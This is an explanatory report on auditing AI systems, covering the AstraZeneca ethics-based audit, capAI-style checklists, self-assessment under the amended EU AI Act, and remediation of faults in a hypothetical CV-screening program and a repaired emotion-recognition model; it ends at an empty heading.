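In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) compare 13 frameworks, including capAI and SMACTR, and object that existing ones depend on documents and occasional reviews. They argue that AI agents that change from hour to hour need continuous checks. That is a fair criticism of a protocol in which a manager types a short description once a year. They propose their own framework, which scored well on a benchmark they also designed, so the score is weak evidence that it works better. A more modest option is to adapt what auditors already do. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) proposes a procedure for auditing machine learning based on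 the ISACA framework, which is widely used for auditing information systems. It keeps the phases of planning, fieldwork and reporting, but treats them as a continuous process because developers keep changing the models.

### AstraZeneca's 2021 audit

AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with over 76,000 employees, had its use of AI audited in the last quarter of 2021. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. Both also co-wrote capAI, and the audit they observed was the kind capAI was meant to support, although the auditors did not use it.

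The audit criteria were AstraZeneca's own ethics principles, which its board had published in November 2020. The company's internal audit function coordinated the work, and an outside firm carried it out for internal decision-makers. Mökander and Floridi call this an external audit. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, it could still be a first-party audit, depending on how much control the company had over the firm.

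The auditors examined how the company governed AI overall, then looked closely at selected projects. They read documents and interviewed staff, but did not test models or inspect code. Some employees found this odd, and one, asked about documentation, said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi defend the approach because it requires less access to confidential material and can improve the way a company builds its future systems. They concede that it cannot verify how the systems affect people.

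Even this fairly light audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, the equivalent of three or four people working full time. About four full-time staff had also spent 2020 and 2021 putting AI governance into practice.

AstraZeneca found it surprisingly difficult to decide what to audit. One manager protested, "We are not doing any AI projects", and described the work as large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques. Internal audit worried that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians feared pointless paperwork for well-established methods. AstraZeneca stopped trying to define AI and listed examples instead. A statistical test in ordinary data analysis was out of scope, but an automated test that assigned patients to different arms of a clinical trial was in scope. The examples helped staff classify their own projects but did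 not give the auditors an inventory. The auditors therefore relied on the business to identify projects for close review, so the people being audited had some influence over what the auditors saw.

Purchased systems were another weak point. When the auditors asked about one system's training data, an employee replied that the company had tried and failed to get access to it, and that they would have to ask the external partner. Mökander and Floridi recommend applying the same requirements to purchased and in-house systems, and writing them into procurement. Otherwise managers have a reason to outsource systems that would fail an audit.

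The audit also had effects before it produced any findings. Managers who knew it was coming talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas developed procedures to show that they followed those principles. Some staff worried that preparing for the audit was becoming the goal.

Mökander and Floridi set out to describe the difficulties of auditing, not to measure its effects, so their study cannot show whether any AI system became safer or fairer. AstraZeneca also funded Mökander's doctoral research. The researchers acknowledge that such funding can create pressure to report good news, although much of what they report is unflattering.

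### Omissions and box-ticking

Shared frameworks could plausibly prevent omissions, limit an organisation's discretion, make results comparable and produce evidence that others can reuse, but these benefits are largely untested. The case for them currently rests on reasoning and on a few experiences like AstraZeneca's. Researchers could test frameworks by giving two audit teams the same program with the same planted faults, letting only one team use a framework, and counting the faults each team finds.

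The claim about omissions is the easiest to believe. Few teams about to launch a product think about how they will switch it off, and capAI's two retirement items would make them do so. But a shared list also has gaps, and they affect everyone who relies on it. None of capAI's 40 items mentions human oversight, even though the draft Act required it, so the software company could complete the protocol without asking whether recruiters ever question the ranking. A company's own list might have the same gap, but it would affect only that company.

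Staff may also complete a list without thinking. Van Schaik warns that people who don't know what a document should contain will produce "paper tigers", and tries to prevent this by adding five maturity levels to each of capAI's items. At the lowest level, the company has no documented approach. At the third, it has formally accepted and uses one, and at the fourth, it also reviews the results. The levels make it harder to pass off a forgotten policy as a working one, but the company still rates itself.

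AstraZeneca's auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, instead of using yes-or-no checklists. One of them said that the most useful information came from listening to the answers and following them up. This takes more skill than using a checklist, and two auditors may follow up different things. A company can use both methods by working through a checklist and then having someone from outside the team ask what could go wrong that the checklist doesn't cover.

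### Discretion and poor fit

A framework limits a company's discretion only over what it specifies. capAI specifies when a company must set its performance criteria, which helps to prevent it from choosing a threshold after seeing the results, but it does not specify the threshold. Floridi and colleagues also warn of "ethics shopping", the practice of picking principles to justify what an organisation already does. Nothing prevents a company from picking a framework in the same way, much as it could search through definitions of fairness for one that its program meets. The company should therefore record which framework and version it will use before it starts testing.

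The more a framework standardises, the less well it may suit the different groups within an organisation. At AstraZeneca, research staff, many of whom worked with patients or their data, thought of risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of it in terms of contracts and money. An identical set of questions would have suited one group better than the other.

Mökander and Floridi respond by distinguishing compliance assurance, which compares a system with laws and regulations, from risk assurance, which uses open questions to examine how it works. They would standardise compliance assurance across a company and adapt risk assurance to each business area. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same company. Because laws differ between countries and sectors, they doubt that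 a multinational can always audit every part against the same substantive standards. They would instead audit every part for risk in a common way, while letting local managers justify their choices.

The disagreement is smaller for a company with one product in one market, which can standardise the legal checks and use open-ended questions for everything else. The company should be able to depart from a requirement that clearly doesn't fit, provided it records the reason and someone other than the product manager approves. Readers can then see the exceptions, and finding 15 in a list of 40 items would give them reason to question whether the list suits the product.

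### Comparing results

Suppose two suppliers offer the supermarket chain screening programs, and both have completed capAI. Supplier A required a ratio of at least 0.8 between the shortlisting rates of comparable women and men, while Supplier B required equal error rates. Each confirms that its model "fulfils the established performance criteria levels". Their scorecards look much the same, which might make the chain less careful in comparing them. The chain knows that each program met a standard its maker chose, but it cannot tell which program is fairer.

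Mökander (2023) argues in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that without a shared understanding of what an audit is, outsiders struggle to verify that a system has been audited. The claim that it has been may then do more harm than good by creating a false sense of security. A shared framework provides some of that understanding, but shared headings alone are not enough.

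Using the same test software, as with AI Verify, removes one source of difference between suppliers' results, but the test data can still differ. Supplier A might report a ratio of 0.92 on its own past applications and supplier B 0.84 on different ones. If the chain had both programs score the same 3,000 supermarket applications, the ratios might be 0.81 and 0.86, reversing the order. Results are comparable when the criterion, the test and the data are the same. A customer can arrange that for a single purchase without any framework, but a framework that included a common test set would save every customer from doing so.

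### Reuse and the cost to small firms

Reusable evidence would benefit organisations that cannot inspect a system's internals. AstraZeneca's auditors could have learned something about the purchased system's training data if the supplier had kept a standard record and agreed to share it. Floridi and colleagues designed the internal review protocol partly for such reuse. It is confidential, but a company can disclose it to a business partner under a contract or use it as evidence in a legal dispute. Reuse requires the record to contain evidence rather than only short descriptions.

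Cost is the main objection. AstraZeneca's 2,000 hours would take up more than a third of a ten-person firm's working time for 14 weeks. A small firm with one product would need far fewer hours, but it would have to recover the expense from a much smaller volume of sales. Mökander and Floridi cite a European Commission estimate of €16,800 to €23,000 for certifying one system under the AI Act, or roughly 10 to 14 per cent of its development cost, and note that critics consider this too low.

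A firm can recover some of the time it spends on a complete file by reusing it. Suppose a small firm spends 120 hours on the file, and each new customer's questionnaire then takes ten hours to answer instead of 40. The firm saves 30 hours per customer, so it recovers the 120 hours with the fourth customer. With only one customer, it spends 90 hours more than it would have without the file.

Van Schaik's respondents thought software like CompAI would especially help small and medium-sized firms, which often cannot afford a compliance specialist. They also pointed out that most organisations would not know how to write the documents it requires. A framework for small firms should therefore include completed examples, and perhaps a shorter set of checks for simple systems.

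Whether the firm recovers its costs depends mostly on its customers. BUKO's respondent saw no value in investing in such a tool before the law required it. The respondent recalled that large numbers of clients had only recently begun to demand proof of data protection compliance, five years after the EU's rules took effect. If the supermarket chain still sends out its own 200 questions, the firm will have to both answer them and maintain the file.

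## Self-assessment with legal effect under the EU AI Act

Unlike capAI, which is voluntary, the AI Act's internal control procedure is compulsory. Once the rules for hiring systems apply, the software company may not put a new screening program on the EU market until it has completed the procedure and declared that the program meets the Act's requirements, though no outsider has to review the evidence first.

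*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Some accounts of the Act still follow the original text or the European Commission's proposal for amending it. The European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council decided on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, and the Official Journal of the European Union published the final wording on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

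### Who assesses what under Article 43

Under Article 43 of the Act, who carries out the assessment depends on why the system is high-risk. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, or because it belongs to a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that other EU laws already regulate.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | Internal control (Annex VI) | None |
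| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | Only under Annex VII |
| Biometrics in other cases | Annex VII | Notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | The procedure in the law on that product, with additions from the AI Act | Depends on that law |

The provider of a biometric system, such as one that picks out faces in a crowd, must use a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. A notified body is an outside assessor that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments under EU law. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing.

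If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment. Under the amended Act on EUR-Lex, the Commission must still entrust the work to notified bodies, and the company pays them.

A company that makes hiring software assesses its own program even when no standard specifies how accurate a screening program should be, which is when an outside assessment would be most useful. VDE explains that the Commission can change this by amending the Act so that systems in other critical areas also need an outside assessment if their providers have not applied standards or common specifications.

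The 2026 amendment rewrote the rule for regulated products. The provider follows the procedure in the law that governs the product, but the assessment must also cover the provider's quality management system and the AI Act's requirements for the system. This procedure takes precedence if the system also has a use listed in Annex III. For example, software that triages emergency patients can be a medical device and also have a listed use, in which case its provider follows the medical device procedure.

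Some product laws let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. For a product that contains high-risk AI, it may do so only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Machinery now falls outside Article 43. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

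### Internal control for the screening program

*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* has only four short points, one of which is an introduction. The other three each require the provider to carry out a check.

The software company first has to verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17. This system is the set of documented policies, procedures and responsibilities the company uses to make sure its products meet requirements. Article 17 lists 13 elements, including data management, testing, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers. A reviewer could check whether the team ran the tests its own procedure required before each of the program's last three releases. If the team skipped half of the tests before the June release, the company is not following its procedure, even if the procedure itself is good.

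The amendment lets any small or medium-sized company comply with certain elements of Article 17 in a simplified way, as long as it has no partner or linked companies. Previously only the very smallest companies could do so. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may also use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The ten-person firm could therefore write a shorter file, but its program would have to meet the same requirements.

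The company must then examine the technical documentation to assess whether the program meets those requirements. For the screening program, the reviewer might look for the following.

| Requirement | What the file should contain | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Known risks, and tests against thresholds set in advance | The limit of 0.8 first appears after the test results |
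| Data | The origin of the past applications and who labelled them | "Qualified" means that a past recruiter liked the applicant |
| Logging | The events that the program records automatically | The logs omit the version that scored each CV |
| Information for deployers | The intended purpose and known limitations | The instructions omit that all the tests used supermarket jobs |
| Human oversight | How recruiters can question and override a ranking | Nobody has tested whether they notice bad rankings |
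| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Results for different groups, and tests with hidden text | The tests bypassed the PDF reader |

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. This helps with one of the main weaknesses of self-audits, which is that a company can choose its threshold after seeing the results. But the Act does not set the thresholds, so a company could still choose a lenient one in advance.

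Annex VI requires the company to examine documents but does not require it to run new tests. A reviewer could read a report that gives a ratio of 0.9, find it clear and complete, and never learn that the test data had leaked into the training set. The Act allows the reviewer to rerun the test, and a company that takes the procedure seriously will do so routinely for the most important results.

The company built the program on another firm's language model, so that firm may hold some of the evidence. The amended Article 25 requires the two firms to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. The company will then not have to rely on its bargaining power alone to get this evidence, although they may still disagree about how much the company needs.

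Last, the company checks that its design and development process, and its monitoring of the program after sale, are consistent with the documentation. If the file describes two model updates a year but the version records show one every month, the company has to change its practice or its file before it can honestly declare conformity. The same applies if the monitoring plan relies on quarterly shortlisting figures from the supermarket chain but the contract does not oblige the chain to supply them. The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

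Annex VI does not specify who inside the company should do this work, so the product manager could carry out all three checks and sign the result. A company that wants the assessor to be independent of the program has to set that rule itself.

If the program passes the checks, the company draws up an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes sole responsibility for the claim that the program complies. It adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. It must also register itself and the program in an EU database before the program goes on sale. The company keeps the technical documentation for ten years and sends it to an authority only on request.

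A notified body's identification number follows the CE marking if that body took part in the assessment. A screening program will normally carry the marking alone because its provider assessed it, though buyers may still take the marking for official approval. The marking does not protect the company from claims for damages, and Jacobs and colleagues caution that passing a conformity assessment often will not prove that a system meets every product safety requirement.

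### What a notified body would do

Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then keeps the quality management system under surveillance. Member states designate these bodies for particular kinds of system. For example, the amended Act has separate codes for text, images and generative AI, so that a body with expertise in face recognition is not automatically allowed to assess a chatbot.

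The notified body has powers that an internal assessor may lack. It can obtain the training and test data where relevant and necessary. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it carries out its own. As a last resort, it can demand access to the model, including its parameters. If the system fails the assessment because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again.

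The notified body also audits the provider periodically to check that it still follows the approved quality management system, and may retest the AI system during these audits. If the Act required Annex VII for hiring, a notified body could ask for the 3,000 applications behind the ratio of 0.9, repeat the calculation, and later ask for the current figure. Under Annex VI, the company has to monitor the program after sale, but nobody has to check periodically that it does.

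### Presumption of conformity and EN 18286

If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the Official Journal, authorities must assume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. A provider can comply in some other way, but then it has to show that its own solution is good enough.

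EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The Commission's citation of the standard took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that wrote the standard, say in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that it "changes everything".

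Its legal effect is much narrower than that. The citation covers Article 17(1), which lists the elements of the quality management system, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The presumption does not extend to the next part of Article 11(1), which requires the documentation to demonstrate that the system complies.

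If the software company follows EN 18286 fully and keeps its file up to date, an authority would have to presume that its quality management system is in order, even if the file includes a shortlisting ratio of 0.61. That presumption would not cover the program's data, accuracy or human oversight. The standard therefore helps mainly with the first check in the internal control procedure, and hardly at all with assessing whether the program treats applicants fairly.

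Summaries of EN 18286 disagree on whether it requires internal audits. Article 17(1) does not list them among its 13 elements, so a company should check the standard itself before claiming the presumption of conformity. Regular internal audits would partly make up for the lack of surveillance in Annex VI, so a company that already carries them out for ISO/IEC 42001 has good reason to continue. However, the European Commission says that ISO/IEC 42001's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

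Quality management is one of ten areas for which the Commission requested standards. The others are:

- risk management
- the quality and governance of datasets
- logging
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment

These standards would help the company most when it examines the technical documentation, but several are running late. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) on logging and *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity were still drafts in July 2026. A company can use drafts to prepare, but they give no presumption of conformity.

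*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure the standards bodies adopted to speed up their work. If the consultation on a draft, called the enquiry, has a positive outcome, the draft skips the final vote, and the technical committee deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A company could therefore gain the presumption of conformity by following a standard with faults that commenters have already pointed out. Those comments are worth reading if the company can get them, because they may show where the standard will change.

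### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The main duties for high-risk systems, including conformity assessment, apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Hiring systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026, but the legislators postponed the duties, citing late standards and countries that were slow to set up their authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the software company will have to assess its program in December 2027 even if the remaining standards are not ready.

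The Act will apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as already on the market if the provider had lawfully sold at least one unit of the same type and model before that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed significantly.

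This exemption gives providers a reason to release products early. The software company could launch its program in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and avoid the assessment. That would be difficult for a company that keeps improving its ranking model, and customers may not want a hiring program that hasn't changed since 2027. Even if the exemption applies, the supermarket chain can make a completed assessment a condition of purchase.

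### Deciding that a system is not high-risk

Before it assesses anything, a provider decides whether the procedure applies at all. The exemption for systems without a significant risk of harm, which include those that do not materially influence decisions, can apply in four situations:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
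- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes their data to evaluate personal characteristics such as performance at work. This is another reason the exemption does not cover the screening program.

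Suppose the software company also sells a tool that condenses each CV into three lines. The tool does not score or rank anyone, and the company considers this preparatory work. But a summary that calls an applicant "a confident communicator" evaluates her, so the tool may well be profiling. A summary that mentions only her two-year career gap and her last job evaluates nothing, but it could still lead recruiters to reject her. If recruiters read the summaries and never open the CVs, the company would struggle to argue that the tool does not influence their decisions.

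A company that decides its tool is exempt avoids the assessment, the declaration and the CE marking. It must still document its reasoning before the tool goes on the market, and authorities can request that document. It must also register the tool in the EU database, but the 2026 amendment shortened the entry. The public entry will still show which of the four situations the company relies on, but will no longer summarise its grounds or list the countries where it sells the tool. The legislators wanted to make registration more proportionate, but the change also makes it harder for a journalist or a rival to notice a weak argument.

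An authority that disagrees can require the company to comply, and can fine it if the company misclassified the tool to get round the rules. But somebody has to suspect a problem first. The company will also have less evidence to show than after a full assessment, because it had no duty under the high-risk rules to test the tool for bias.

The provider can reduce the risk of error by treating the classification as a small audit. To measure the tool's influence, it could give three groups of recruiters the same 200 applications, with the summaries for only one group, and ask each group for a shortlist of 20. Comparing the two groups without summaries shows how much recruiters disagree anyway. Suppose those two groups agree on 14 names, but the group with summaries agrees with each of them on only eight. If the gap persists in repeated trials, the company can hardly claim that its tool doesn't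 affect decisions. Someone outside the product team should then make the classification.

The supermarket chain has a similar problem with the regional manager who pastes CVs into a chatbot. A deployer takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment, if it changes the purpose of a general system so that the system becomes high-risk. The lawyer William Dunning has pointed out that it is unclear whether sorting CVs with a chatbot counts as such a change. If it does, the amended Article 25 normally requires the original provider to supply documentation, disclose known failures and allow tests. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can easily put this in its terms of use. The chain would then have to assess a system it knows almost nothing about, so it would be wiser to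 forbid managers from sorting CVs with a chatbot.

### Vague requirements and weak safeguards

Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2022) examined the draft Act from an auditor's point of view in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*. The changes they most wanted included verifiable criteria in place of vague concepts and stronger institutional safeguards for assessments that rely on internal checks.

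The final Act still leaves much undefined. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so a program that agrees with experienced recruiters on 91 per cent of applications may or may not comply. The company itself decides whether it does, using whatever guidance is available. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a practical guide to conformity assessment, but it is not binding. The missing harmonised standards should eventually help more, though even they may describe how to choose and justify a threshold instead of setting one.

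The internal control procedure includes no independent reviewer, second signature or routine submission of the file to an authority. The Act relies on the prospect of a later inspection and a fine, which may be remote. If an authority inspected one in every 200 hiring programs each year, chosen at random, a given program would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of being inspected within five years. Complaints would make inspections of bad programs more likely, but applicants often don't know that software ranked them.

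There is nevertheless a reasonable case for internal control. In a recital to the Act, the legislators explain that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because certifiers' experience is in product safety and the listed uses carry different kinds of risk. For example, a certifier who can test a lift brake may not know how to assess a hiring shortlist. Jacobs and colleagues report that the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product rules, also advises legislators to choose the least burdensome procedure that suits the product and its hazards.

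Notified bodies would also have to interpret vague requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy, and two of them might disagree. They also face commercial pressure. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. A similar arrangement led to false pollution reports in Gujarat. Internal control at least makes clear who is responsible if the declaration is wrong.

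These arguments support self-assessment most strongly as a first phase, while standards and expertise develop. They are less convincing as a justification for the missing safeguards, because the legislators could have required an independent reviewer inside the company without involving a notified body.

### A one-time assessment

Jacobs and colleagues object instead that Annex VI requires only a one-time assessment of the quality management system and the monitoring after sale. They argue that a single inspection cannot settle whether an AI system complies if the system keeps learning or if nobody can fully predict its behaviour. Much then depends on how the company deals with surprises, and only repeated checks can show whether it follows its own procedures. All four write in a personal capacity but work for Germany's national accreditation body, which assesses the organisations that carry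 out conformity assessments. They know the subject well, but their profession would gain from more outside assessment.

Their objection is persuasive for the screening program. The applicants change, the company updates the model, and recruiters may come to rely on the ranking more each month. Some changes will be large enough to require a new conformity assessment, but the shortlisting ratio can drift slowly from 0.9 to 0.7 without any change to the program. The monitoring that the Act requires should detect the drift if the company carries it out properly, but Annex VI does not require anyone to check later that the company has done so.

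The case for internal control concerns who should assess the program, not how often, so it does not resolve this objection. The legislators could have kept notified bodies out of hiring and still required providers to repeat the three checks every year. A company can adopt that rule voluntarily, and the second round should cost much less than the first if the company has kept its file up to date.

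### Gaps for regulated products

For AI in regulated products, Jacobs and colleagues found that some product laws allowed an assessor to examine the system without examining the provider's quality management system. Under the Commission's proposal, an assessor could in some cases have examined the organisation without testing the system. Their article appeared on 17 July 2026, a week before the final regulation. The adopted text requires assessment of the quality management system, keeps the rules on examining documentation, obtaining data and running tests, and adds the surveillance rules from Annex VII. On paper, AI in a medical device therefore now faces closer scrutiny than AI that decides who gets a job interview.

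It is less clear how these additions work when a manufacturer applies harmonised standards and uses no outside assessor. Annex VII assigns approval and surveillance to a notified body, but none is involved in that case, so manufacturers will need guidance on who should perform these tasks.

Another gap is that the Act treats AI in a regulated product as high-risk only if the law on that product requires an outside assessment, and most of those laws predate concerns about AI. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical devices, most of which need no outside assessment even when the danger is great. Software made to order for a single patient, whose advice could lead to a fatal treatment decision, could therefore fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, in which case its maker would not have to carry out even an internal assessment under the Act. Jacobs and colleagues think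 the legislators probably did not intend this and called for an urgent correction, but the 2026 amendment did not make one.

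## Remediation: from a finding to a corrected system

A nonconformity is a finding that a system does not meet a requirement. A correction removes one instance of the fault, whereas a corrective action removes its cause. Suppose the software company requires that a gap in employment must not lower an applicant's score by more than two points out of 100. Its auditors submit 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap, and find that the screening program takes off 11 points on average. A recruiter at the supermarket chain could make a correction by rereading the application from the woman with the two-year gap and interviewing her, but the program would still mark down the next applicant with a gap. A corrective action would change whatever makes the program deduct the points.

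The company and the chain need to repair the program as well as correct its past results, or they will face the same complaint every month. The repair alone won't help the people the program has already marked down, but the chain's logs show who they are, so it can reconsider everyone the fault affected, including those who never complained.

### From severity to closure

The severity of a nonconformity should determine how fast the company acts. Auditors of management systems commonly grade nonconformities as major or minor, but the grade doesn't identify what to repair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a method that adds a diagnosis to each finding under ISO/IEC 42001, includes two major nonconformities at the robotaxi company Cruise. The most pressing weakness was monitoring in one and the process for making improvements in the other, so the two needed different actions despite having the same grade.

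Before anyone knows the cause, the company and the chain can contain the fault by limiting the harm it does. The chain receives 50,000 applications a year, or nearly 1,000 a week. If 15 per cent of applicants have a gap, each week of investigation exposes about 140 more people to the fault. The chain could have recruiters read every application with a gap, or switch the ranking off. Containment can be crude because it is temporary, but it needs an end date, or recruiters may still be reading these applications a year later with the program unrepaired.

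To find the cause, the engineers need a guess they can test. They may suspect the part of the program that counts the months between jobs, so they can switch it off and rerun the pairs. If the deduction falls from 11 points to one, they have probably found how the program detects a gap. If it falls only to eight, the program must also be detecting gaps in some other way, perhaps from total years of experience.

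Even a clear result would not explain why the program penalises gaps. If the company trained it on the decisions of past recruiters who rejected applicants with gaps, a new version may learn to penalise the same applicants from another clue, such as a course for people returning to work. Relabelling the training data would cost more than removing one calculation, but would deal with more of the cause.

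The criterion affects which repair the engineers choose. Suppose the company had only its criterion for the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates, and the ratio had dropped to 0.7. The easiest repair would be to add a few points to every woman's score. Women with gaps would still rank below otherwise identical women without them, men with gaps would get no help, and scoring applicants differently by sex may break discrimination law. That repair would fail the criterion for gaps, but a program could meet that criterion and still have a ratio of 0.7 for other reasons. A company that has both criteria should retest against both, whichever one the program failed.

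In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), practitioners who had found a failure in a generative AI system wanted to repeat the attack after the repair and compare the results. The attack then becomes a regression test, which a team reruns whenever the system changes. But engineers who know the 200 pairs of CVs can adjust the program until those particular pairs pass, so the auditors also need pairs that the engineers have never seen. They should also rerun the tests that the program passed before, in case the repair has broken something else.

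Repeated attempts create another problem. Suppose a useless repair has a 10 per cent chance of passing the retest by luck. If the engineers try ten useless repairs, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The company should record every attempt, and keep back a final set of CVs for the auditors to use only once.

Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should decide whether to close the finding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for companies that use AI to do AI research, includes a procedure for this. Each finding that requires a repair has a deadline. When the owner thinks the repair is complete, the auditors check it, and the audit's restrictions stay in place until the status becomes "Remediation Verified". This gives the owner a good reason to finish. People who disagree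 with a finding can appeal to a review board. But the follow-up covers only the required repair, so it could miss a new fault that the repair introduced.

The company should withdraw the system if it cannot find the cause of a serious fault or if repairs keep failing the retest. Sometimes no repair is enough because the law prohibits the use itself. Since February 2025, the EU has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. A supermarket that used it to check whether cashiers looked cheerful would still be breaking the law if it made the software more accurate.

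### A repaired emotion-recognition system

Emotion recognition is also the subject of a rare published account of an AI system that failed an assessment, was repaired and then passed. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) covers work on the software behind RIOT, an art installation by Karen Palmer. A webcam captures the viewer's face as they watch a film about a riot, and the plot changes depending on whether the software detects anger, fear, calm or surprise.

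Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) made the first assessment in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, applying the Fraunhofer catalogue to the original software, EmoPy, mainly by reading its public documentation. They rated the need for protection as medium in four of the catalogue's six dimensions and examined two of those four, reliability and fairness. They judged that reliability could be certified with better documentation and robustness tests, but that fairness would need much larger changes, because nobody had defined which groups were at risk or how to measure fairness. They therefore calculated no fairness metric, as they explain in *AI Certification and Assessment Catalogues* (2025).

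A company would normally pass such findings to its developers. EmoPy no longer had any, so the process stopped at the verdict. For the 2026 study, Autischer and colleagues rebuilt the model as EmoTorch, which allowed them to change it, and treated it as equivalent to the original. EmoTorch may not be a close copy, since their 2025 paper reports about 15,600 trainable parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) for the original, while the 2026 paper reports about 1,700 for EmoTorch. They accept that the two may behave differently in some cases, but argue that this does not matter for a study of the assessment process.

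The catalogue's questions influenced how Autischer and colleagues corrected the system. Its fairness criteria require results for separate groups, but the images came with no information about the people in them. The team used FairFace, a program that estimates race, gender and age from a photograph, and found that most of the faces were Caucasian and middle-aged. They then added a third image collection, RAF-DB, to FER-2013 and CK+, and labelled each image by group. They also halved the number of "calm" faces, which had outnumbered the others.

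To make the model more robust, they trained it on copies of the images altered to imitate conditions that might occur in webcam use, such as dim light, blur, hair across the face and head coverings. The old version had used 28 general alterations. They also replaced the model with a much larger one and changed how it learned.

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 20,940 | 23,630 |
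| Trainable parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Group labels | None | Gender, race and age |
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Mean confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

Autischer and colleagues then completed the catalogue's questions again and concluded that the system met its requirements for reliability and fairness.

### Why 27 per cent confidence is close to guessing

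The rebuilt model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its chosen emotion, was only about 27 per cent even when the choice was correct. A model that had learned nothing could assign 25 per cent to each of the four emotions.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers. If pᵢ is the probability of each emotion, the formula is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

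Entropy is zero when the model puts all the probability on one emotion. It reaches its maximum, ln 4 (about 1.386), when all four are equally likely. The model's entropy of 1.38 was therefore almost as high as possible.

The model was still right about 54 per cent of the time, when guesses would have been right about 25 per cent of the time. It usually ranked the emotions in a useful order but gave them nearly equal probabilities. The original training method, cosine proximity loss, may explain this. It compares the direction of the model's output with that of the right answer and ignores the output's size, so nothing in training pushed the model towards high probabilities. The new method, cross-entropy loss, rewards a high probability for the right answer, so it would tend to raise confidence even if the model became no better at reading faces.

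Higher confidence is an improvement only if the model's accuracy justifies it. When a well-calibrated model is 70 per cent confident, it is right about 70 per cent of the time. The old model's confidence was far below its accuracy. If the new figures for confidence and accuracy come from the same images, the repaired model is overconfident by about ten percentage points (78.7 per cent confidence against 68.19 per cent accuracy). That hardly matters in an art installation, but someone who used the confidence score to decide which results to double-check would check too few. A better criterion for the retest would have limited the difference between confidence and accuracy.

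Autischer and colleagues conclude from the confidence scores that testing can expose faults that documentation doesn't show. EmoPy's documentation reported accuracy and showed which emotions the model confused, and on that evidence the first assessment found that the system performed "well enough". They found the problem with the confidence scores only when they ran a model. They add that the Fraunhofer catalogue relies on documentation and never directly calls for the assessor to examine code. Their conclusion is sound, but they found this fault in the rebuilt model, and the original may not have had it.

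### How well the pass stands up

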